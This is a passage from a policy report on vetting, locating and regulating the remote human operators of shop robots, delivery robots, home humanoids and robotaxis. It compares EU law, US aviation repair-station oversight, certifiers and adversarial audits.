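It is also unclear how independent the operators' employer is. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) describes Astro Robotics as a Philippine startup with an exclusive partnership with Telexistence. But Telexistence, a Japanese company, called Astro "our local Philippines corporation" in a 2023 job advertisement, *VR Operator*. The difference matters to a shop owner with a complaint, because Telexistence has more control over a subsidiary than over a vendor like those Waymo uses in the Philippines. Telexistence mentions its operators in its announcement of the 2027 rollout but not where they work, so the robots in the new shops may or may not be operated from Manila.

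Astro Robotics asks for a college degree, good English and daily attendance at an office in Pasay, part of Metro Manila, in its job advertisement *Robot Operator*. The advertisement lists no criminal record check or robotics qualification. Philippine employers often request a police clearance later in the hiring process, so the omission is weak evidence that Astro does no checks. Requiring operators to work at the office gives Astro some of the protection of a supervised centre.

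Shop owners can decline the robot, but shoppers have no obvious way to know when someone in Manila is controlling it. Oitzman notes that remote staff can also fix errors without involving the shop's employees. Few people would have much reason to object, since the robot works in a fridge and its cameras mostly show drinks.

### Pilots for pavement robots

Delivery robots carry meals and groceries at roughly walking pace. A remote pilot may help one across a road or free it when it gets stuck. *Delivery Robot Pilots*, a job advertisement from the outsourcing firm Open Access BPO, requires a high school diploma, written English and confidence with Google Maps, and lists gaming experience as a plus. The pilot's duties include ensuring safety during each delivery, but the advertisement does not require knowledge of traffic rules.

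Starship, one of the largest delivery robot companies, has described its robots as 99% autonomous. If that means 99% of the distance travelled, a robot on a two-kilometre trip would need a person for only 20 metres. Those 20 metres could easily be a road crossing, the most dangerous part of the trip, so the pilot's skill still matters even if a person rarely controls the robot.

Several American states have passed laws on these robots, starting with Virginia in 2017. The laws typically limit the robots' speed, require insurance, and require someone to be able to monitor or control each robot. They generally leave that person's training to the company.

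Customers can usually choose another form of delivery, but pedestrians cannot choose whether a delivery robot films them or takes up part of the pavement. In 2019, a student who uses a wheelchair reported being stranded in a Pittsburgh street because a Starship robot was blocking the kerb ramp. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial of the robots.

The robots carry far less energy than a car. A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h has 40 times the mass and ten times the speed of a 50 kg robot at 5 km/h, so its kinetic energy is greater by a factor of:

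40 × 10² = 4,000

Even a gentle collision with a robot could knock over a frail person and break their hip. Pilots therefore need to be able to recognise people who are unsteady, blind or using a wheelchair, a skill that driving tests hardly cover.

### A remote worker inside the home

NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In its launch statement, 1X said that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it did not know. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first.

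That still seemed to be the case in late 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot already on sale but working under an operator in a VR headset. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, says the first deliveries to consumers have begun. 1X has not published a takeover rate that would show how quickly NEO is becoming more independent.

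BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operators work at 1X's California headquarters. This is consistent with 1X's job advertisement *Robot Operator, Swing Shift*, which offers on-site work in Palo Alto and San Carlos from 3 p.m. to 11:30 p.m., initially in research settings and later in customers' homes.

The subscription price may make it hard to keep the work in California. If an operator there costs $25 an hour, a month's subscription pays for:

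$499 ÷ $25 = 20 hours

That is about 40 minutes a day, before 1X pays for the robot or anything else. Astro's operators earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, according to Outsource Accelerator. At the top of that range, $499 would cover about 270 hours of work. Unless NEO soon learns to do most chores alone, 1X will have a strong incentive to move its operators abroad or ration their time.

The evidence on how remote operators are vetted is poor. Robots In Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an entry in a third-party directory, states that all operators undergo background checks and sign confidentiality agreements. This may be true, but buyers should not rely on it unless 1X confirms it. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention remote operators, and leave the detailed conditions to terms of sale that customers receive when they buy.

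### What an owner can refuse

1X gives NEO's owners more control than Telexistence or Starship gives the people around their robots. Customers use an app to schedule a session and list the chores, which a remote operator then carries out (Fortune, 2025). According to BGR, owners can end a task at any time, and the robot's ears light up blue while an operator has control. Owners can also mark rooms as no-go zones, and NEO can blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's policy on using customers' data for training, which lets them opt out.

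These protections are useful, but an owner who refuses all remote sessions has a $20,000 robot that can't yet do much housework. Børnich has also said that 1X needs customers' data to improve the product. Owners can freely refuse only if NEO is still reasonably useful without remote sessions.

The owner also agrees on behalf of other people. A visitor, a lodger or a child may not know what the robot's blue ears mean, and may be in another room when they light up. Blurring hides faces but leaves bank statements, medicines and family photographs visible, unless 1X blurs those too.

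The controls also depend on software. Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, and an intruder who took over the robot might be able to turn off the blue light or ignore a no-go zone. An indicator wired directly to the remote connection would be harder to defeat, and so would a physical switch that cut the connection.

Owners cannot easily check who is operating their robot, whereas they can see whether a cleaner is the same person who came last week. 1X could show each operator's photograph or staff number in the app and keep a record of sessions that the owner can read, which would help a family report a problem.

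### Why a criminal record may matter more than a driving licence

A dishonest operator of a home robot could learn where the owners keep their jewellery and when they go on holiday. 1X's order page for NEO lists "Get the door" as an example of what the robot can do by itself, so an operator might also be able to let in an accomplice. Criminals could also bribe an employee to collect this information, as they did at Coinbase.

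An operator could injure someone during an ordinary chore, such as by leaving a hot pan within a toddler's reach or giving an elderly person the wrong tablets, even when the robot works as designed. An opinion article in The Robot Report suggests that humanoids could let remote workers serve hotels and eldercare facilities as well as homes. The risk will grow if companies do this.

A driving licence shows almost nothing about whether someone is fit to operate a robot in a home. Careful identity checks, a search for convictions for theft, violence or abuse, and training in how to behave around children and frail people would be more relevant. These requirements would be excessive for someone who only uses a robot to pick up cans in a Japanese shop's fridge. That operator could still disrupt many shops at once, so a secure login matters more for that job than a clean criminal record.

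### The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is the general law that comes closest to regulating remote operators. Article 14 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that a person can understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems ("deployers") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the manufacturer's instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

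Neither article had begun to apply to high-risk systems by late 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties until December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Stocking shelves, delivering meals and folding laundry are not on that list. A robot could still count as high-risk under the product rules, generally if its AI has a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the robot. But the May agreement leaves AI in machinery largely to machinery law, so Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to many of these robots.

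The Act also does not apply to a robot in Tokyo or California unless its output is used in the EU. If NEO went on sale in Germany, a family that bought it would not be a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use at home. 1X might be one, since its staff would operate the robot as part of their jobs.

The Act could protect some remote operators more clearly than it regulates them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their behaviour. Software that scored a remote operator's attention could therefore be high-risk even if the robot was not.

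### Product safety, data protection and employment law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines, who can remotely stop or restart a machine or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can do this only while able to see the machine's movement and surroundings, directly or through cameras. Such supervision would be useful for delivery robots. The regulation also requires safety-critical software to be protected against corruption. Household appliances can fall under separate rules, so the regulation might not cover NEO.

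From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to be protected against unauthorised access. The Act also covers remote software that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, which might include the program an operator uses. It does not specify who may be an operator.

European data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk. If a separate company in Manila could watch video from a home in Berlin, that would count as sending personal data abroad, and the companies would need safeguards such as standard contract terms. The law therefore makes overseas operation harder but does not prohibit it. It also generally lets employers process criminal records only where national law allows, so a robot company that wanted to vet its operators thoroughly might have no clear legal basis for doing so.

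Employment law also has mixed effects. American employers must inspect documents proving each new employee's identity and right to work, but North Korean workers have repeatedly passed this check with stolen identities. The requirement does not cover a vendor's staff in the Philippines. California also bars most employers from asking about convictions before they make a conditional job offer. Health and safety law may help with cybersickness, the nausea that VR headsets can cause. Outsource Accelerator names it as a risk of the Manila job.

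| Law | Operator's identity | Place of work | Workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence and training, where the duties apply; no identity proofing | No rule | Security of the AI system, not specifically the desk |
| EU product laws | Protection against unauthorised access | No rule | Manufacturer's remote software may be covered; no approved computer required |
| EU data protection law | Appropriate security; no set method | Safeguards for transfers outside Europe | Appropriate security; no set method |
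| Employment law | Document check at hiring in some countries | No general rule | Health and comfort |

None of these laws specifically requires a robot company to authenticate the operator at every login, keep operators in the customer's country or use device attestation. After a breach, a regulator could argue that "appropriate" security should have included some of these measures. The word gives a company little practical guidance on how to equip a new centre.

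### Should robot operators have a credential of their own?

Supporters of a credential could point out that some employers ask for little. *AI Robot Operator*, a job advertisement in the Philippines from the staffing firm KMC Solutions, lists an understanding of cybersecurity as a "nice-to-have" alongside experience in professional gaming. Customers can't interview the operators, but a public register could stop someone fired for spying on one family from getting a similar job elsewhere.

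California already requires home care aides who work for agencies to pass a fingerprint check and join a state registry. It would be odd not to require the same of someone who uses a robot to do an aide's work, such as helping a frail man out of his chair.

However, California does not require ordinary house cleaners to register, and most of NEO's early work resembles theirs. A single credential would also have to cover very different jobs. Using a robot to right fallen bottles takes different skills from guiding one past a blind pedestrian, and both jobs will change as robots learn to do more alone. Regulators also have almost no public data on operators' mistakes to use in designing an exam.

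Cost is another objection. The TSA estimates that vetting a drone worker costs $244, which is nearly a month's pay for some of Astro's operators. Many workers could not afford to apply if they had to pay such a fee themselves, though an employer could pay it more easily.

The case for vetting operators who can see into homes is much stronger than the case for an exam, which is weak at this stage. Legislators could require identity and criminal record checks for those operators alone, which would also give European employers the legal basis they may lack for such checks. Legislators could also require companies to report injuries, thefts and privacy breaches during remote sessions, and use those reports to decide whether an exam would help and what it should test.

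## What can be enforced, by whom, and where enforcement fails

Enforcing a rule for remote operators requires someone who can check compliance and someone who can act on violations. In the table below, "company policy" means that no specific rule applies but companies report their own practice. "Absent" means that there is neither a specific rule nor a reported company practice.

| Regime | Identity | Credential | Location | Workstation |
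|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, U.S. federal level | Company policy | Company policy | Company policy | Company policy |
| Robotaxis, California | Company policy | Law | Company policy | Company policy |
| Driverless trucks, U.S. federal level | Company policy | Draft | Draft | Company policy |
| Remote drivers, Germany | Law | Law | Law | Law |
| Technical supervisors, Germany | Law | Law | Absent | Law |
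| Drones within sight, U.S. | Law | Law | Law, in effect, because someone must see the drone | Absent |
| Drones beyond sight, U.S. | Draft | Company policy | Absent for staff | Draft |
| Cargo ships, international code | Absent | Voluntary code | Absent | Voluntary code |
| Robots in shops, streets and homes | Company policy | Company policy | Company policy | Company policy |

A ban on remote driving from abroad is still only a recommendation in Britain. Japan requires companies to train their supervisors but does not license them, and the effect of China's trial guide depends on each city.

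Binding rules are most common for credentials, perhaps because an inspector can ask to see a licence. It takes more work to find out who is using an account, from which building and on what computer.

### Identity depends on another government's records

The employer or its vendor does the first background check on a worker in Manila, but a California regulator can confirm the result only with help from the Philippine government, which holds the identity and criminal records.

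Under the Apostille Convention, a treaty that covers both countries, a government attaches a certificate to an official document to confirm that the signature and seal are genuine. This makes a forged police clearance easier to detect. But the certificate does not verify the document's contents, so it would not reveal that Carla had obtained a genuine clearance in Elena's name.

EU governments have a better system for criminal records. Each keeps a record of its own citizens' convictions anywhere in the EU, and the others can request it through a shared network, ECRIS. California's DMV is not in that network, so it would have to rely on whatever records the worker or employer provided.

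Privacy law also limits what an employer may collect. The Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012 treats a person's offences, health and government licence numbers as sensitive. A company may process this information only with consent or on another listed ground, such as a law that provides for the processing. An American regulation would probably not count as such a law, so a vendor would have to rely mainly on consent. The vendor also needs a legitimate purpose for collecting fingerprints or recording screens, and may collect no more than that purpose requires.

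The same Act largely exempts data that companies lawfully collect from residents of other countries and send to the Philippines for processing. Philippine law may therefore protect an assistant's fingerprints more than the video of Los Angeles pedestrians that the assistant watches.

### Credentials depend on recognition and on the right test

A foreign licensing authority can confirm that it issued a licence, but a regulator still has to judge what skill the licence demonstrates. Shipping has an international convention for this, but remote assistance has no agreed standard of skill to compare licences against. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, says one draft document on remote assistance needs a lot of work to address practical safety concerns, and offers his own list of roles as a better starting point for a future SAE standard.

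The operating company holds the best evidence of a remote assistant's skill, which is their record of right and wrong answers. The company may not want to reveal a high error rate, so a regulator that accepts the company's certificate without seeing that record has not verified the credential.

### Location depends on evidence about a person

The most reliable way to check where an operator is working is to have someone in the room, such as a supervisor, an auditor or a government inspector. Payroll and tax records are less reliable, because employers reported the wages of some North Korean workers to the American tax authorities under stolen names.

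A better check is for an inspector to compare the number of people at work with the number of active accounts. Suppose 40 assistants are at their desks in a Texas centre at 3 p.m., while the company's servers show 46 active accounts assigned to that site. Six accounts then need an explanation. The comparison works only if the inspector gets the server records from the operating company, because a dishonest vendor could leave the extra accounts off its own list. The inspector also has to make the comparison on the spot, before anyone can log out.

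### Workstations depend on access to the vendor's premises

The operating company can check a vendor's computers remotely through device attestation, but it cannot tell who else is looking at the screen. Checking that requires access to the building, which the vendor controls. A foreign regulator also needs the host government's permission to inspect.

Screen recordings could replace some visits, but employers are not always free to make or share them. In a German centre with a works council (an elected body that represents employees), the employer generally needs the council's agreement before it installs software that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. If an American regulator ordered the company to hand over the recordings, the order would be enforceable under EU data protection law only if it were based on an international agreement. Without one, the company would need another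 legal ground for sending the data.

Regulators can avoid part of this conflict by asking for less data. To investigate a wrong answer, they need to know what the assistant saw on the screen, what the assistant answered and when, but they usually don't need a recording of the assistant's face.

### Penalties and the operating company

A regulator that proves a violation may still be unable to punish a foreign vendor or worker. Courts in many countries refuse to collect another government's fines. The United States and the Philippines have an extradition treaty, but it covers only conduct punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. That might include fraud by a bribed remote assistant, but probably not a careless answer.

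Regulators depend on the operating company because it has a permit and assets they can reach. But its liability for carelessness by a vendor's staff is uncertain, because the common law generally makes employers liable for the carelessness of their employees but not of independent contractors, with some exceptions. Legislators could close this gap by making the operating company as responsible for a vendor's staff as for its own.

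American airlines are already responsible for maintenance they contract out, but they have not always supervised it well. In 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without making them safe. The NTSB blamed the contractor, ValuJet for overseeing it poorly, and the FAA. The contractor's workshop was in Miami, so foreign law did not prevent better oversight.

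A contract can give the operating company the right to audit its vendor and to claim money if the vendor breaks the rules. The company can take such a claim to arbitration. Under an international convention, courts in the United States and the Philippines must enforce the award in most cases, but the company will recover little if the vendor has no money.

Clothing brands have long used audit rights, which subcontracting can defeat. After a fire killed at least 112 people at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh in 2012, Walmart said that a supplier had moved work there without its permission. An operating company can look for hidden subcontracting of remote assistance in its own server records. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a vendor with 20 assistants on duty can give at most 40 answers a minute, so records showing 60 mean that someone else is also answering.

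### Aircraft repair stations abroad

American airlines regularly send planes to foreign workshops for safety-critical maintenance, and the FAA certifies these "repair stations". The FAA's *Drug and Alcohol Testing of Certificated Repair Station Employees* (2024) covers about 977 of them in 65 countries. They are the closest large precedent for an overseas remote operations centre, and American regulators have decades of experience with them.

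The FAA's main power over a foreign station is through the station's certificate. A domestic station's certificate lasts until the station surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. A foreign station's first certificate typically lasts a year, and the station must then apply to renew it every two years. If the station refuses to cooperate, the FAA can let the certificate lapse without involving a foreign court.

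Inspection has been harder. *Aviation Safety* (2016), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the FAA had trouble making both routine and unannounced visits. Some inspectors needed entry approval from the host government, access approval from the station and sometimes approval from the local aviation authority. Travel rules could also require an invitation from the station they were inspecting. Tight travel budgets led to cancelled visits.

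Inspectors in six of 11 FAA offices told GAO that unannounced visits gave a more accurate view of daily operations, but those in three offices thought they were no more useful than announced ones, because a station could not change its complex maintenance procedures at short notice. That argument is weaker for a remote operations centre, where a vendor could replace an unqualified assistant or clear phones off the desks in minutes.

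Congress now requires FAA inspectors to visit every foreign repair station each year without warning the station, but the inspectors must also respect international agreements and the host country's law. ARSA (2024), the repair stations' trade association, interprets the agreements as requiring notice to the partner government but not to the station. It suggested telling stations which months inspectors might come, so that key staff would be present. A dishonest station could then follow the rules only in those months.

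In 2016, Congress gave the FAA 180 days to ensure that repair station staff in safety-sensitive jobs had passed background checks. In their *Letter to Administrator Bedford on Implementation of Foreign Repair Station Safety Requirements* (2026), members of Congress complain that the rules on background checks and mechanics' qualifications were still unfinished almost ten years later. American stations must employ certified mechanics in certain senior roles, while foreign ones can rely on training or 18 months' practical experience. Congress would accept an equivalent foreign licence, and ARSA wants this to include licences from any country that follows the international aviation standard.

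The FAA finished the rule on drug and alcohol testing, but foreign repair stations have until December 20, 2027 to comply, nearly 16 years after Congress ordered it. Several governments had objected that the United States was overriding their sovereignty, and some prohibit drug tests before hiring. In response, the FAA offered to recognise a country's existing system if it detects or deters drug and alcohol misuse, educates staff, and has a process for those who return to work after a violation. After the deadline, American airlines may not use foreign maintenance staff unless a recognised system or an FAA programme covers them. The FAA can enforce that ban against the airlines in the United States.

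Recognition is also much cheaper. The FAA estimated that it would cost about $117,000 if all 65 countries applied, compared with $56 million over five years if every station adopted the American testing programme. Part of the saving comes from the FAA relying on the foreign government or station to make sure that staff follow a recognised system.

A regulator that wanted to rely on Philippine inspectors of remote operations centres should test their inspections first, because foreign authorities may not be ready for the work. By the end of 2014, the FAA had handed the main oversight of 450 repair stations, 63% of all the foreign stations it certified, to authorities in 19 European countries. According to a summary in *Audit Reports*, the FAA met its deadline for the transfer without ensuring that those authorities were fully prepared or had completed their initial training.

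Better data could help the FAA choose which stations to visit. In 2016, GAO recommended that the FAA track how much critical maintenance each airline sends to each station. In March 2026 the FAA still refused, calling volume an ineffective indicator of risk. Airlines must now report where they had heavy maintenance done abroad and what safety defects resulted, according to ARSA's *Maintaining Simplicity in Newly Required Part 121 Reports*. The law also requires the certificate number of the person who approved the work. Similar reports for remote assistance would let a regulator compare the dangerous answers given at each centre and trace each one to a person.

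ARSA objects that GAO found no specific violations or safety problems at foreign stations. The objection is fair because weak inspection does not prove that aircraft are unsafe, but inspectors who seldom arrive unannounced are also less likely to find violations. Inconsistent inspection is a concern at domestic stations too. AIN's *DOT IG Begins Third FAA Repair Station Oversight Audit* (2026) reports that government auditors are examining whether FAA inspectors apply the same standards to stations inside the United States.

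Congress has also barred airlines from signing new contracts for heavy maintenance in countries whose aviation oversight the FAA rates below international standards. A similar rule for remote operators could allow centres only in countries that inspect them properly and share the results. No international body yet sets a standard for inspecting remote assistance for cars, so legislators would have to write one.

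### Outside certifiers and shared registers

A private certifier can visit a foreign centre without the diplomatic difficulties that government inspectors face, because the vendor can invite it in. But private certifiers can miss serious fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding European certification. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland (a different company from the TÜV SÜD that audited Waymo), made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

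EU rules now require certifiers to visit medical device makers without warning at least once every five years. A certifier of a remote operations centre should also compare the vendor's records with the operating company's, since checking the paperwork of the breast implant maker PIP might have shown its certifier what it was buying.

A shared register can help companies find out whether an applicant was dismissed by another company. In 2010, Congress ordered the FAA to create a database of pilots' records for airlines to check before hiring, but the FAA did not issue the final rule until 2021. In 2019, a cargo plane crashed near Houston, killing three people. The NTSB found that the first officer had concealed training failures from his employer, and named the FAA's delay as a contributing factor.

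A register of remote assistants would need to include vendors' staff abroad. Vendors might let an assistant who performs badly resign quietly instead of reporting a dismissal. The law would therefore have to require reports, and operating companies would have to check for omissions. Assistants would need a way to correct false entries. The register would be only as reliable as the identity checks at hiring.

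### Wansley's case for testing the whole operation

In the abstract that Solum posted, the law professor Matthew Wansley argues that regulators should actively look for unreasonable risks but let companies choose how to manage them. Wansley proposes using adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

In an adversarial audit, the auditor tries to make the system fail. At a remote operations centre, the auditor might ask the help desk to replace a "lost" login key, or see whether anyone stops a stranger from sitting at an empty desk. In undercover tests whose results leaked in 2015, Homeland Security's testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Inspections of the screeners' training records would probably not have revealed so high a failure rate.

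An auditor could also test assistants without entering the building, by sending recorded scenes through the company's system as if they were live requests. The company would have to stop the answers from reaching a real car. If assistants answered 300 school-bus questions without an error, the auditor could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of no errors would be:

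0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions. The method is therefore good at finding serious weaknesses but does not measure rare mistakes well. It also would not catch a bribed assistant who answered every question honestly until the day of the attack.

Adversarial audits are harder to arrange abroad. An auditor who broke into a Manila vendor's computers without permission could be committing a crime under Philippine law. The vendor would therefore have to consent in advance, but it could agree to tests at any time during the year without learning the dates.

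Emergency simulations would address the kind of failure that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco. On the earlier assumptions about that power cut, 70 assistants could answer each of 829 cars about once every six minutes. If a simulation also disconnected the Philippine centres and left 35 assistants, the interval would double:

829 ÷ (35 × 2) = 11.8 minutes

A simulation could show whether a company can handle its cars' requests for help when the connection and the power fail on the same evening, before a real disaster causes this. Unlike a fixed staffing ratio, this test would let a company pass either by hiring more people or by reducing its cars' requests for help. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that advises the U.S. government, similarly recommends that the monitoring of fleets and operations centres withstand disruptions and adversarial threats.

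In an emergency, officials or the company could use geofencing, an electronic boundary that vehicles must obey, to keep robotaxis out of an area. If every car needs an answer after two minutes of driving, 70 assistants who together give 140 answers a minute can keep up with at most 280 cars. Keeping the number of cars in the blackout area below that would prevent a lasting queue. The boundary has to be set early, because a car already waiting at a dark junction may need an assistant's help to leave.

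California has adopted a form of geofencing for emergencies. Emergency officials can send a company a message defining an area, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Federal officials also want companies to stop obstructing emergency crews, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Geofencing is easier to enforce than rules on foreign staff because the cars and the officials are in the same place. The messages need strong authentication, however, because an attacker who could send one might clear a city's robotaxis off the roads.

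### Fixed minimum rules

Companies' methods differ so much that some fixed rules would be arbitrary. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. If a regulator limited average latency to 250 milliseconds, Waymo's Philippine centres would barely pass. Motional would fail, although its assistants are in Las Vegas, because its signals take 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the assistant. The limit might not make anyone safer if the cars were standing still.

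Australia has moved in the direction Wansley favours. The National Transport Commission had proposed a power to make prescriptive rules for remote driving, but its *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024) suggests more targeted measures. In France, DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a government guide to methods, says that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, its safety demonstration must cover that intervention. The company can choose the method but has to explain how it would work in the situations the vehicle may meet.

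This kind of flexibility depends on companies admitting that remote staff affect safety. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman accuses the industry of avoiding accountability by claiming that assistants only give hints. A company that defined its assistants as irrelevant to safety could leave them out of its safety demonstration, and a regulator would then need other evidence to challenge the company. Wansley's audits could supply that evidence by showing what a car does after an assistant gives a wrong answer.

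Fixed rules are more useful than a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk where every company needs the same result and an inspector can easily check it. No company has a good reason to let two people share an account or to let a drunk remote assistant answer questions about the road. A rule requiring personal logins gives the regulator a clear violation to act on, whereas under a general duty the company could argue for months that its own method was good enough.

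An audit finds a problem only if the auditor happens to test for it, and a small regulator can carry out few audits. With a fixed rule, every company at least knows what to do before anyone visits. But companies can comply with a fixed rule, such as California's licence requirement, on paper and not in practice, and an adversarial test is a good way to find out whether the rule is working.

Wansley's audits would still need some fixed rules. Auditors cannot test a centre in Manila if the vendor turns them away, or trace a wrong answer if the company has deleted the log. As a condition of its permit, a state could require the operating company to keep its own copy of the records and ensure that all its vendors accept unannounced tests. If a host government would not let the auditors in, the company could move the work elsewhere or restrict that centre to questions that cannot affect how a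 car moves.
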